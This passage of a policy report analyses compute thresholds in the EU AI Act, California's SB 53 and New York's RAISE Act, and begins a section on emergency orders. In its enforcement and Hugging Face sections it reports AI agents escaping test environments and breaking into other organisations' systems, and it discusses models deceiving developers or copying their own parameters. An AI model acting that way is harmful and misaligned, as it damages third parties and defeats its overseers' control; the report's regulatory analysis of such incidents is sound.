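A company can use its notification to argue that its model is an exception. It has to show, for example with benchmark results, that the model is not among the most advanced, or that it poses no systemic risk for some other reason. Good safeguards are not an acceptable reason, because the Commission regards them as a way of managing the risk rather than proof that there is none. The duties continue while the Commission decides. If the Commission agrees, the duties stop, but the company must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

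The standard for this exception changes over time, because "most advanced" means most advanced at the time of notification. Each year, a company notifying a model that only just passes 10^25 has a better case. But the company makes its case when it notifies, and Article 52 provides no later review based only on a model's age.

The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria, listed in Annex XIII of the Act, include the model's size, training data, benchmark results and reach. The Act presumes that reach is high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. A company whose model is designated can ask for a reassessment after six months, and every six months after that.

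### What the company has to do

Companies with systemic-risk models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce risks from the "development, the placing on the market, or the use" of the model, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*. They must protect the model against theft and attack, and report serious incidents. The Commission counts it as a serious incident if a model copies its own parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, out of the company's systems.

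These duties add to lighter ones for all general-purpose models, such as documenting the model, having a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data. The Commission's rough test for "general-purpose" combines another compute threshold, 10^23 operations, with the ability to generate language, or images or video from text. A model that can only play chess or forecast the weather is not general-purpose, however much compute it used. A narrow but dangerous model, such as one that only designs proteins, would probably also fall outside the systemic-risk rules.

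The duty to "assess and mitigate" risks is fairly loose, but a voluntary code of practice fills in much of the detail. Most of the relevant companies have signed it, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. Companies that don't sign must show by other means that they comply, and can expect more questions.

### Counting to 10^25

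There is a common shortcut for estimating how much computation it took to train a language model:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the pieces of text, often a word or part of one, that a model reads and writes. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. In training, working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six.

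Training a model with 100 billion parameters takes 600 billion operations per token, so the model reaches the threshold of 10^25 operations after about 16.7 trillion tokens. A model twice as large would reach it after half as many tokens.

The guidelines also let companies estimate computation from their hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the running time in seconds, each chip's top speed and the share of that speed actually used. Nvidia's H100 chip can do up to 989 trillion operations a second. At half that speed, 10,000 of them would reach 10^25 operations in about 23 days. If each chip cost $2 an hour to rent, the total would be about $11 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford but most universities could not.

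Companies may estimate training compute with any method they believe is accurate to within 30%. A company that honestly reports 8 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold, could therefore have used 1.04 × 10^25. This margin hardly matters for a model trained with ten times the threshold, but it makes the threshold much less exact for models close to it.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula gives the amount of computation needed for one pass through the training text. The law also counts the computation used for anything else meant to improve the model before release, and the guidelines explain what this includes.

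| Computation | Counts towards 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Main training run and the company's later training of the same model | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic (AI-made) training data, including samples later discarded | Yes |
| Training other models whose parameters are merged into this one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |
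| Failed experiments and research that only teaches staff something | No |
| Training a larger model that this one learns from | No |
| Training separate models that grade this one's answers | No |
| Answering users after release | No |

Generating synthetic data can push a model over the threshold. Suppose a company trains a 100-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 9 × 10^24 operations. The model then generates 5 trillion tokens of synthetic data, and the company keeps the best tenth for further training. Generation takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so it adds 10^24 operations. Training on the best tenth adds another 3 × 10^23. The total is 1.03 × 10^25, just over the threshold. Counting only the training on all 15.5 trillion tokens gives 9.3 × 10^24, just under it.

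Reinforcement learning raises a similar problem. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. The guidelines' examples don't include the computation used to generate these attempts, but it presumably counts under the general rule that companies should include all computation that contributed to the model's abilities. The computation used to train a separate grading model does not count.

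The formula also assumes a dense model, one that uses all its parameters for every token. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion per token takes 4.5 × 10^24 operations to train on 15 trillion tokens. Using all trillion parameters in the formula would overstate this by a factor of 20.

The biggest gap is probably distillation, in which a smaller model is trained on a larger one's answers. If a trillion-parameter "teacher" generates a trillion tokens and a 50-billion-parameter "student" trains on them, generating the text takes 2 × 10^24 operations and training the student takes 3 × 10^23, together less than a quarter of the threshold. The teacher's own training might have taken 10^26, but none of that counts towards the student. The Commission could still designate the student or, because it defines a "model"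 broadly, perhaps treat it as a later stage of the teacher.

The count also excludes computation at the time of use. Many models now give better answers if they work through a problem at length first. Two models with the same training compute can therefore differ a lot in what they can do, depending on how long users let them run.

### Models that someone else modifies

The Act doesn't specify when a business that trains an existing model further becomes legally responsible for the modified model, so the European Commission chose another threshold, a third of the computation used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10^25 operations, a business that uses more than 10^25 to modify it normally becomes the provider of a new systemic-risk model. A business that can't find out or estimate the original figure should use a threshold of a third of 10^25, about 3.3 × 10^24.

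The Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach this level. This helps a hospital that wants to adapt a model to write better discharge letters. But removing a model's safety training can take a tiny fraction of the original computation, so a threshold of one third seems a poor proxy for dangerous changes. The Commission reasons that the original company cannot foresee the risks of such a large modification. It presumably expects the company to foresee the risks of smaller ones, including the risk that someone will remove the safeguards.

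### Compute as a first filter

The best argument for a compute threshold is that it identifies models worth testing before anyone can test them. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that compute correlates with capabilities and risks, that companies can estimate it early and that outsiders can verify it. They would use the threshold to decide which companies must notify regulators and test their models, and the test results to decide what precautions are needed, since they don't think compute shows how dangerous a particular model is. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2025) make a similar case in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, and add that the threshold can be hard to evade because training a powerful model requires a lot of compute. Heim co-wrote both papers, so they are not independent endorsements.

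A compute threshold can be applied earlier than the obvious alternative, which is to test what models can do. Test results also depend on how hard the testers try. A company that wants to avoid regulation could try less hard, but it would struggle to train a competitive model without using a lot of compute.

Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so nobody can say which dangerous abilities will appear at 10^25. Smaller models keep overtaking larger ones. Llama 3 8B, which Meta released in 2024, outperformed Falcon 180B, a 2023 model with more than 20 times as many parameters, and by the formula above it took only about a fifth of the computation to train. Cohere, the AI company whose research lab Hooker led at the time, published much the same argument in *The Limits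 of Thresholds* (2024). Cohere builds models, so it has a stake in how governments regulate them.

Supporters can reply that this example compares models from different years, and that the Commission can change the threshold as methods improve. Among models trained in similar ways at about the same time, more compute still tends to mean more capability. This reply is less convincing for distillation and for long computation at the time of use, because both weaken the link between training compute and capability even among models released at the same time.

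The other reply is that the Act doesn't rely on compute alone. A company can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a capable model that used little compute. This answers Hooker's objection in principle, but the Commission has to notice such a model and make the case for designating it. In February 2026 an internal note listed the systemic-risk criteria among the tasks the Commission was postponing, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

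The 10^25 threshold can be a useful way to choose which models to examine, even though Hooker is right that it is a bad measure of danger. Dangerous models below the threshold may get no scrutiny at all, which is worse than making developers of harmless models do some unnecessary paperwork and testing. That is a reason to keep the threshold fairly low and make it easy to exempt harmless models. The Act allows for exemption at notification, and it should probably allow for it again once a model has fallen behind newer ones.

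### Pressure to change the number

The Commission can change the threshold without a new law by adopting a delegated act, a kind of regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. Article 51 requires the Commission to make such changes "when necessary" to keep up with the state of the art.

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that by July 2025 France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who often warns about the technology's dangers, also supported a revision. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the European Commission had still not committed to an update in April 2026, when tens of models were expected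 to pass 10^25 within months. The Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as "currently under review".

The delay is easier to understand given the conflicting evidence. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, told the law firm Pinsent Masons that large numbers of models were probably above the threshold, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that a model could reach frontier capabilities with less compute. The first point supports a higher threshold and the second a lower one. Regnier also said that the threshold should be supplemented with benchmarks. Companies want to know the threshold before they plan a training run, and every revision makes that harder.

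### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

The Commission can now demand information, test models and order companies to reduce risks. It can also have a model restricted or withdrawn from the EU market, and fine its maker up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Procedural rules that took effect on August 10 set out, among other things, how companies must give the Commission access to a model and how they can respond to its findings, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

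The Commission's AI Office is responsible for enforcement. It had about 140 staff before the new powers began, 40 of whom worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor companies and that the Commission had set up a confidential channel for whistleblowers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by October critics in Europe were complaining about the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

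The office prefers to start with technical discussions. MLex (2026) reported on September 7 that the office's first regulatory step was to send information requests to more than 30 AI companies around the world. The Act requires the Commission to publish and update a list of systemic-risk models, but the Commission may omit trade secrets.

The rules faced their first serious test in the summer of 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. According to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had broken into any organisations in the EU.

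On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had so far only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

Politics may also slow enforcement. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Euronews (2026) that the US government might treat enforcement as an attack on American business, as it had when the Commission sought to fine Google under another law.

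### Whether the Act covers a model still in testing

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used only for research or prototyping before then. The 10^25 threshold therefore takes effect only once a company markets the model. Product safety laws often work this way because a faulty product can't harm customers until someone sells it, but an AI agent that finds a way onto the internet can do damage long before launch.

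Some lawyers think this means the Act doesn't cover the summer's incidents, since both happened during testing. The Commission could answer this argument in at least three ways.

One is that the companies had in effect already put the models on the market by using them internally. The Commission told MLex that internal use might qualify, and that it would judge each incident separately. Its guidelines give the example of a model used for internal work that is essential to providing others with a product or service. An unreleased model that writes the code for a company's chatbot could fit that description. A model that the company is only testing fits it less well, particularly if the tests take place in the United States.

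According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the exception for models used only for inessential internal work that doesn't affect people's rights does not cover systemic-risk models. This somewhat supports the Commission's position. However, the exception concerns models that a company has built into a system already on the market or in service, so it may not settle the status of a model that has never been released outside the lab.

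The second answer looks stronger. The Commission treats everything a company develops from one large training run as the same model, from the start of that run onwards. If an experimental agent came from the same run as a product already on sale in Europe, the company's duty to assess risks would cover the experiment too. This reading fits the Act's wording on risks from "development", and people familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. But it depends on how each model was made, and the duty would not cover an unreleased model from an entirely new training run.

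The third is that the research exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, told MLex that the Act can't create a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent leaves a controlled environment and starts operating in the real world. That is sensible policy, but a company could answer that it never meant to test in the real world and that the escape was an accident.

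Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, said that judging incidents case by case did not give companies enough legal certainty. He thinks the Act needs updating if the exemption covers such incidents. Companies must already notify the Commission of a large model before they finish training it, so legislators could make some duties start at that notice rather than at launch.

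Even if the Commission wins this argument, some of its powers won't help much. It lists restricting models from the European market among them, so Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, seems to have been wrong when he told MLex that the AI Office cannot do this. But he also pointed out that a restriction may achieve little if the model remains available on the internet, and there is nothing to withdraw if a company has never released the model. If a model escapes during testing, the useful powers are to demand information, order better containment and impose a fine, but the Commission would normally use them only after the damage.

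## The threshold of 10^26 operations in American law

The American threshold of 10^26 operations is ten times as high as the EU's. President Joe Biden introduced it in Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023, and California and New York later wrote it into their own laws. As of 2023, no known model had taken that many operations to train, so the rule would apply only to the next generation of models. With the chips and rental price used above for the European threshold, 10^26 operations cost about $112 million, compared with $11 million for 10^25. By the end of 2026, however, some of the models with which Anthropic was advancing the frontier had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

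### Three thresholds in one executive order

Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry. Companies had to tell the Commerce Department about their largest training runs, their measures to protect the resulting models from theft, and the results of safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters too.

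| What a company had to report | Threshold | Rough equivalent in Nvidia H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| A general model | More than 10^26 operations | 100,000 chips for 23 days |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | 1,000 chips for just over two days |
| A computing cluster in one data center | 10^20 operations a second at top speed | 101,000 chips |

The biological threshold was a thousand times lower because models trained on DNA or protein sequences are much smaller than chatbots and might help someone design a pathogen. The cluster threshold let the government learn about the computers before anyone had trained a model on them. At its theoretical top speed, a cluster at that threshold would reach 10^26 operations in less than 12 days.

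The order did not specify how precise each operation had to be. An H100 does about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with the 16-bit numbers assumed here, so about 50,000 chips could also have met the cluster threshold.

The Commerce Department proposed detailed reporting rules in September 2024 but had not finished them when President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. California's law has no equivalent of the order's biological threshold. It covers only general-purpose models, so a model that only designs proteins falls outside the law at any size.

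### California's first attempt

State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco used the federal threshold in SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in August 2024. The bill applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors.

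The California Legislature's *SB 1047* would also have required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model by regulation every year, starting by January 1, 2027, to keep the threshold current.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Exactly a year later he signed Wiener's SB 53, which has the same compute threshold but much lighter duties.

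### Who counts as a frontier developer under SB 53

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Its definitions build on one another, as the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the act, makes clear:

- A foundation model is an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks.
- A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations".
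- A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model, or started to, and who has used or intends to use that much computing power on it.
- A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, so it accumulates from version to version. Suppose a company trains a model with 9.5 × 10^25 operations, then uses another 10^25 to update it. The updated version has a total of 1.05 × 10^26 and is a frontier model, although the original was not.

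A business that adapts another developer's frontier model is not covered, because it has not itself used 10^26 operations. American law has no equivalent of the EU's one-third rule for modified models.

A company decides for itself whether it has passed the threshold, and SB 53 does not require it to tell the state if it has. The reports companies must publish about their models do not have to include training compute either. In the EU, by contrast, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks.

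SB 53 also has no end date. A company that has trained one frontier model remains a frontier developer indefinitely, although it can drop out of the "large" category if its revenue falls.

### Duties and deadlines

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a short transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model. The report gives basic facts such as the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. The developer must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or punish safety staff for reporting serious dangers.

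"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

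A frontier developer has 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

- Someone gains access to a model's internal parameters, changes them or steals them, and a person is hurt or killed as a result.
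- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person is hurt or killed as a result.
- A model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

Large frontier developers must also write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they test for catastrophic risks and reduce them. They must review it every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. Their transparency reports must include summaries of their risk assessments. They must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their own models internally, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. This last duty covers unreleased models, which partly fills the gap that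 the EU's AI Act leaves for them.

SB 53 lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million for each violation, but only from a large frontier developer. It sets no fine for a smaller developer that fails to report an incident. Even for a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of that revenue, compared with the EU's maximum of at least 3%.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, with a threshold of 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs. That version also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. This clause addressed the gap that distillation leaves in the EU's count.

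Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it closer to SB 53 and adopt California's revenue test of $500 million. New York kept a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting safety incidents. Fines can reach $3 million for repeat violations. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

Illinois has since passed its own law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as combining transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

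### Frontier models below the threshold

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, added that outside estimates had typically been too high.

According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, the figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows the main training run. SB 53 counts reinforcement learning too, so if Anthropic had left it out of the figure, some of these models might have been above the legal threshold.

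Anthropic did not say which of its models exceed the threshold. In a reply to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir Nesov guessed that the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, took more than 10^26 operations to train, and that several versions of the smaller Opus took fewer. If he is right, the threshold still covers Anthropic's largest models. But Nesov is an outsider, and he had previously guessed that the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations, which is also above the threshold.

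"Most" implies that at least one Claude model released in 2026 reached the threshold, which would make Anthropic a frontier developer, and a large one because its revenue is far above $500 million. But most of the duties in SB 53 apply to a particular frontier model rather than to everything the developer makes.

| Duty under SB 53 | Model above 10^26 | Smaller model from a company that also has a frontier model | Smaller model from a company that has never had one |
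|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Yes, if the company is large | No | No |
| Transparency report at release | Yes | No | No |
| Summaries of risks from internal use | Yes, if the company is large | No | No |
| Incident report within 15 days | Yes | Encouraged, not required | No |
| No false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Protection for safety staff who report dangers | Yes | Yes | No |

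SB 53's ban on false statements covers a developer's "management of catastrophic risk", and this part of the act defines catastrophic risk as a risk from a frontier model. A company that lied about a smaller model's ability to help make a bioweapon would therefore probably not break SB 53, though it might well break other laws.

Only the whistleblower section covers reports about smaller models, because it defines catastrophic risk in terms of foundation models, with no compute threshold. It protects only those of a frontier developer's employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees who report a danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

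Anthropic publishes detailed safety reports on its Claude models anyway, so the gap has probably made little difference to what the public knows about them. But the company could stop publishing reports on models below the threshold without breaking SB 53. A company that reached the frontier without ever passing 10^26 operations would have no duties under the act.

### How fast a fixed threshold goes out of date

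Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates the improvement at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two. The requirement falls tenfold about every 15 months (1 ÷ log₁₀(6) years).

A legislature would therefore have to cut its threshold by about 14% every month to keep it at the same level of capability. The next table shows how the required cut depends on the rate of improvement, and its last two columns give the operations needed in December 2026.

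| Efficiency gain per year | Time for a tenfold fall | To match 10^26 operations at SB 53's signing, September 2025 | To match 10^26 operations at Biden's order, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 25 months | 2.7 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Sixfold | 15 months | 1.2 × 10^25 | 3.9 × 10^23 |
| Tenfold | 12 months | 6.6 × 10^24 | 8.0 × 10^22 |

The slow and fast rates give answers that differ by a factor of four over the 14 months since Newsom signed SB 53, and by a factor of about 40 over the three years since Biden's order. The calculation gives fairly good reason to think that a threshold set in 2023 is out of date, but the range is so wide that it is a poor way to work out a new one.

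The rate is uncertain partly because of how researchers estimate it. Epoch AI, a research group, uses trends in models' benchmark results and training compute to calculate how much of the improvement came from extra computation and how much from better software. Companies usually keep the compute figures secret, so much of the data consists of outside estimates, which Kaplan says have been too high for Claude.

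This error does not necessarily distort the rate. If outsiders had overestimated every model's compute by the same factor, the estimates of compute growth and software progress would be unaffected. But if that factor has grown over time, real compute has risen more slowly than estimated. Better software must then explain more of the improvement, and the true rate would be faster than sixfold.

Other problems make the calculations too alarming. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In a hypothetical example from the paper, a new design saves 10% at 10^20 operations but makes a run at 10^25 four times as efficient. Gains measured at the frontier may therefore be a poor guide to what somebody could do with 10^23 operations, so the lowest figures in the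 table are the least reliable. Some small models also owe their abilities to distillation from a large one, so a company may need to train the large model first.

Better efficiency does not automatically push frontier models below the threshold, because companies can use the savings to train more capable models. In *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the law firm Orrick expected more models to pass 10^26 operations as chips improved and investment grew, so that the law might cover developers it was not meant for.

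A fixed compute threshold can become over-inclusive and under-inclusive at the same time, whereas the circuit breaker's old 250-point threshold became only over-inclusive as share prices rose. A company with inefficient methods and a large budget can pass 10^26 operations with a mediocre model, while a more efficient competitor stays below the threshold with a better one.

The Claude disclosure is a bigger problem for SB 53 than the drift calculation. In the act's opening findings, legislators said they were targeting the "very most advanced" systems and accepted that models behind the frontier might need another law later. They can therefore tolerate last year's best model becoming cheap to copy, but they presumably did not expect some of this year's best models to fall below the threshold.

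### The Hugging Face break-in

SB 53's first serious test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California officials said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in a post on December 4 that relying solely on the compute threshold of 10^26 operations had left the incident outside regulation, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If the agents ran on a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, SB 53 required no report, regardless of how much damage they did.

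But a lower compute threshold might not have helped. The break-in apparently injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so it does not fit the first three kinds of critical safety incident. The fourth requires a model to deceive its own developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. One could argue that agents escaping from a supposedly isolated test did that, but that argument could easily fail. SB 53 requires companies to report disasters and a narrow class of deception, which leaves out most near misses.

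Pho reports that Wiener thinks Newsom should have signed the original bill, SB 1047. Wiener has a point about near misses, since the bill would have required a report within 72 hours if, for example, a model acted on its own in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. But it would not have solved the problem McCandlish describes, because it applied to models above the same 10^26 threshold and added a cost test.

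The Los Angeles Times reported that in November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the break-in, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made it foreseeable. Such a claim doesn't depend on how many operations it took to train the model.

No fine under SB 53 appears to have become public. Outsiders can't tell how many incidents companies have reported, because the act exempts the reports from California's public records law. Starting on January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor an anonymised summary every year. A low number in the first summary could mean that little went wrong, or that companies weren't required to report most of what did.

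### Why legislators wanted a high threshold

The main reason for the threshold, according to the findings in SB 53, is that the state wanted warning of serious risks from the most advanced models while "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier." In July 2025, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, presented the expanded bill as a transparency requirement for the largest AI companies.

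The high threshold also fits the act's modest purpose. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, describes the act as a way to gather evidence for later policy. Regulating too early could entrench bad rules and waiting could leave the public exposed, so California asks the companies that know most to disclose what they do. On this view, the state can start with a handful of companies and learn from them. Several of the report's contributors have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that receives incident reports.

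Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* also preferred SB 53 to its predecessor, but only provided that California keeps updating its definition of "frontier". Critics thought the bill had become too narrow by the time it passed. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that legislators weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry.

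Among other late changes, legislators excluded foundation models below the compute threshold and removed the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the act covers, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Without those two changes, the state might have been able to respond within months to the figures Anthropic disclosed for Claude.

The critics' best reply on small companies is that the revenue test already protects them. According to an earlier California State Assembly analysis, a committee added a $100 million test to avoid overburdening start-ups, and the final act raised it to $500 million. For the heavier duties, then, a high compute threshold does little for start-ups and mainly exempts very rich companies' models that use less compute.

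The revenue test also leaves a gap, because a laboratory can raise billions from investors before it sells anything. Until its revenue passes $500 million, it needs no safety framework and faces no fine under the act, even if it has a frontier model.

IT之家 reports that Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. That makes the recommendation more credible than a proposal that would mostly burden others, but outsiders can't check the comparison while competitors keep their figures secret.

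### Who can change the number

California's Department of Technology must review the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. It then sends recommendations to the legislature. As of August 2026, the state's official listing for *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* showed no report filed.

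Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology can only recommend a new threshold, and the legislature has to pass a bill to change it. The European Commission can change its threshold without a new law, and SB 1047 would have given a state agency similar power. Most California bills take effect on January 1 of the following year, so if the department recommended 10^25 operations this winter and legislators agreed promptly, the change would probably apply from January 2028. If the computation needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, a capability that takes 10^25 operations in January 2027 would take about 1.7 × 10^24 by then.

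The act also gives the department criteria for a good definition: companies should be able to tell before training whether it covers them, the test should be simple, and outsiders should be able to verify the result. The first two favor compute over tests of a finished model's abilities. Compute does less well on the third as long as the law lets companies keep the amount they used secret.

In November, the California governor's office announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), signalling that the state might go beyond disclosure. Mandatory standards would make the choice of threshold more important, because models below the threshold would be exempt from safety standards as well as disclosure.

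The federal government could settle the matter instead. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and California was still implementing SB 53 in November 2026. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and it requires the Department of Technology to follow a federal definition where that suits the act's purposes.

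The next federal threshold may therefore matter more than California's review. In October 2026 Politico obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. The draft treats models above 10^25 operations as frontier models. The draft would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). SB 53 uses the same figures to define a catastrophe.

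Critics called the draft both too broad and too weak. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, objected that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). That could happen if the threshold applied without a revenue test, since a well-funded start-up can already afford 10^25 operations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thought the draft far too weak to offer as an opening position. Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the draft left out some of what the company would like in law, partly because newer ideas about slowing development were not yet ready to put into legal language.

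## Emergency orders: Italy and ChatGPT in 2023, the United States and Anthropic in 2026

In the spring of 2023, an emergency order in Italy cut off access to ChatGPT for four weeks. In June 2026, a US emergency order led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models worldwide. Neither government had a law written for the purpose, so Italy used data protection law and the United States used export controls.

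### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On March 20, 2023, a data breach at OpenAI exposed ChatGPT users' conversations and subscribers' payment details. Ten days later, the president of Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. The authority announced the order on March 31, according to AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023). The order formally restricted data processing and did not ban the chatbot, but OpenAI can't answer people without processing what they type, so it blocked access from Italy.

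The power came from Article 58(2)(f) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets national authorities limit or ban the processing of personal data. The order took effect when OpenAI received it, and the company had 20 days to reply, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The Garante's internal rules let its president act alone in urgent cases, and the four-member board ratified the order on April 8.

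The authority published its reasons and repeated them in its final decision, Garante Privacy (2024). It accused OpenAI of not telling people how it used their data and of having no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models. ChatGPT also gave out false information about people, and nothing stopped young children from using it, although OpenAI meant it for users over 13.

These were reasons to investigate, but they don't explain why the authority couldn't wait for its own board to meet. The lawyer Carlo Blengino made this objection on an Italian mailing list on April 2, in a message Benedetto quoted in a reply. The objection is fair, because ChatGPT had been available for four months, and keeping Italians off the site did nothing about personal data OpenAI had already used for training. Urgency was easier to justify for children and for the conversations OpenAI was still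 collecting every day.

### What OpenAI had to change

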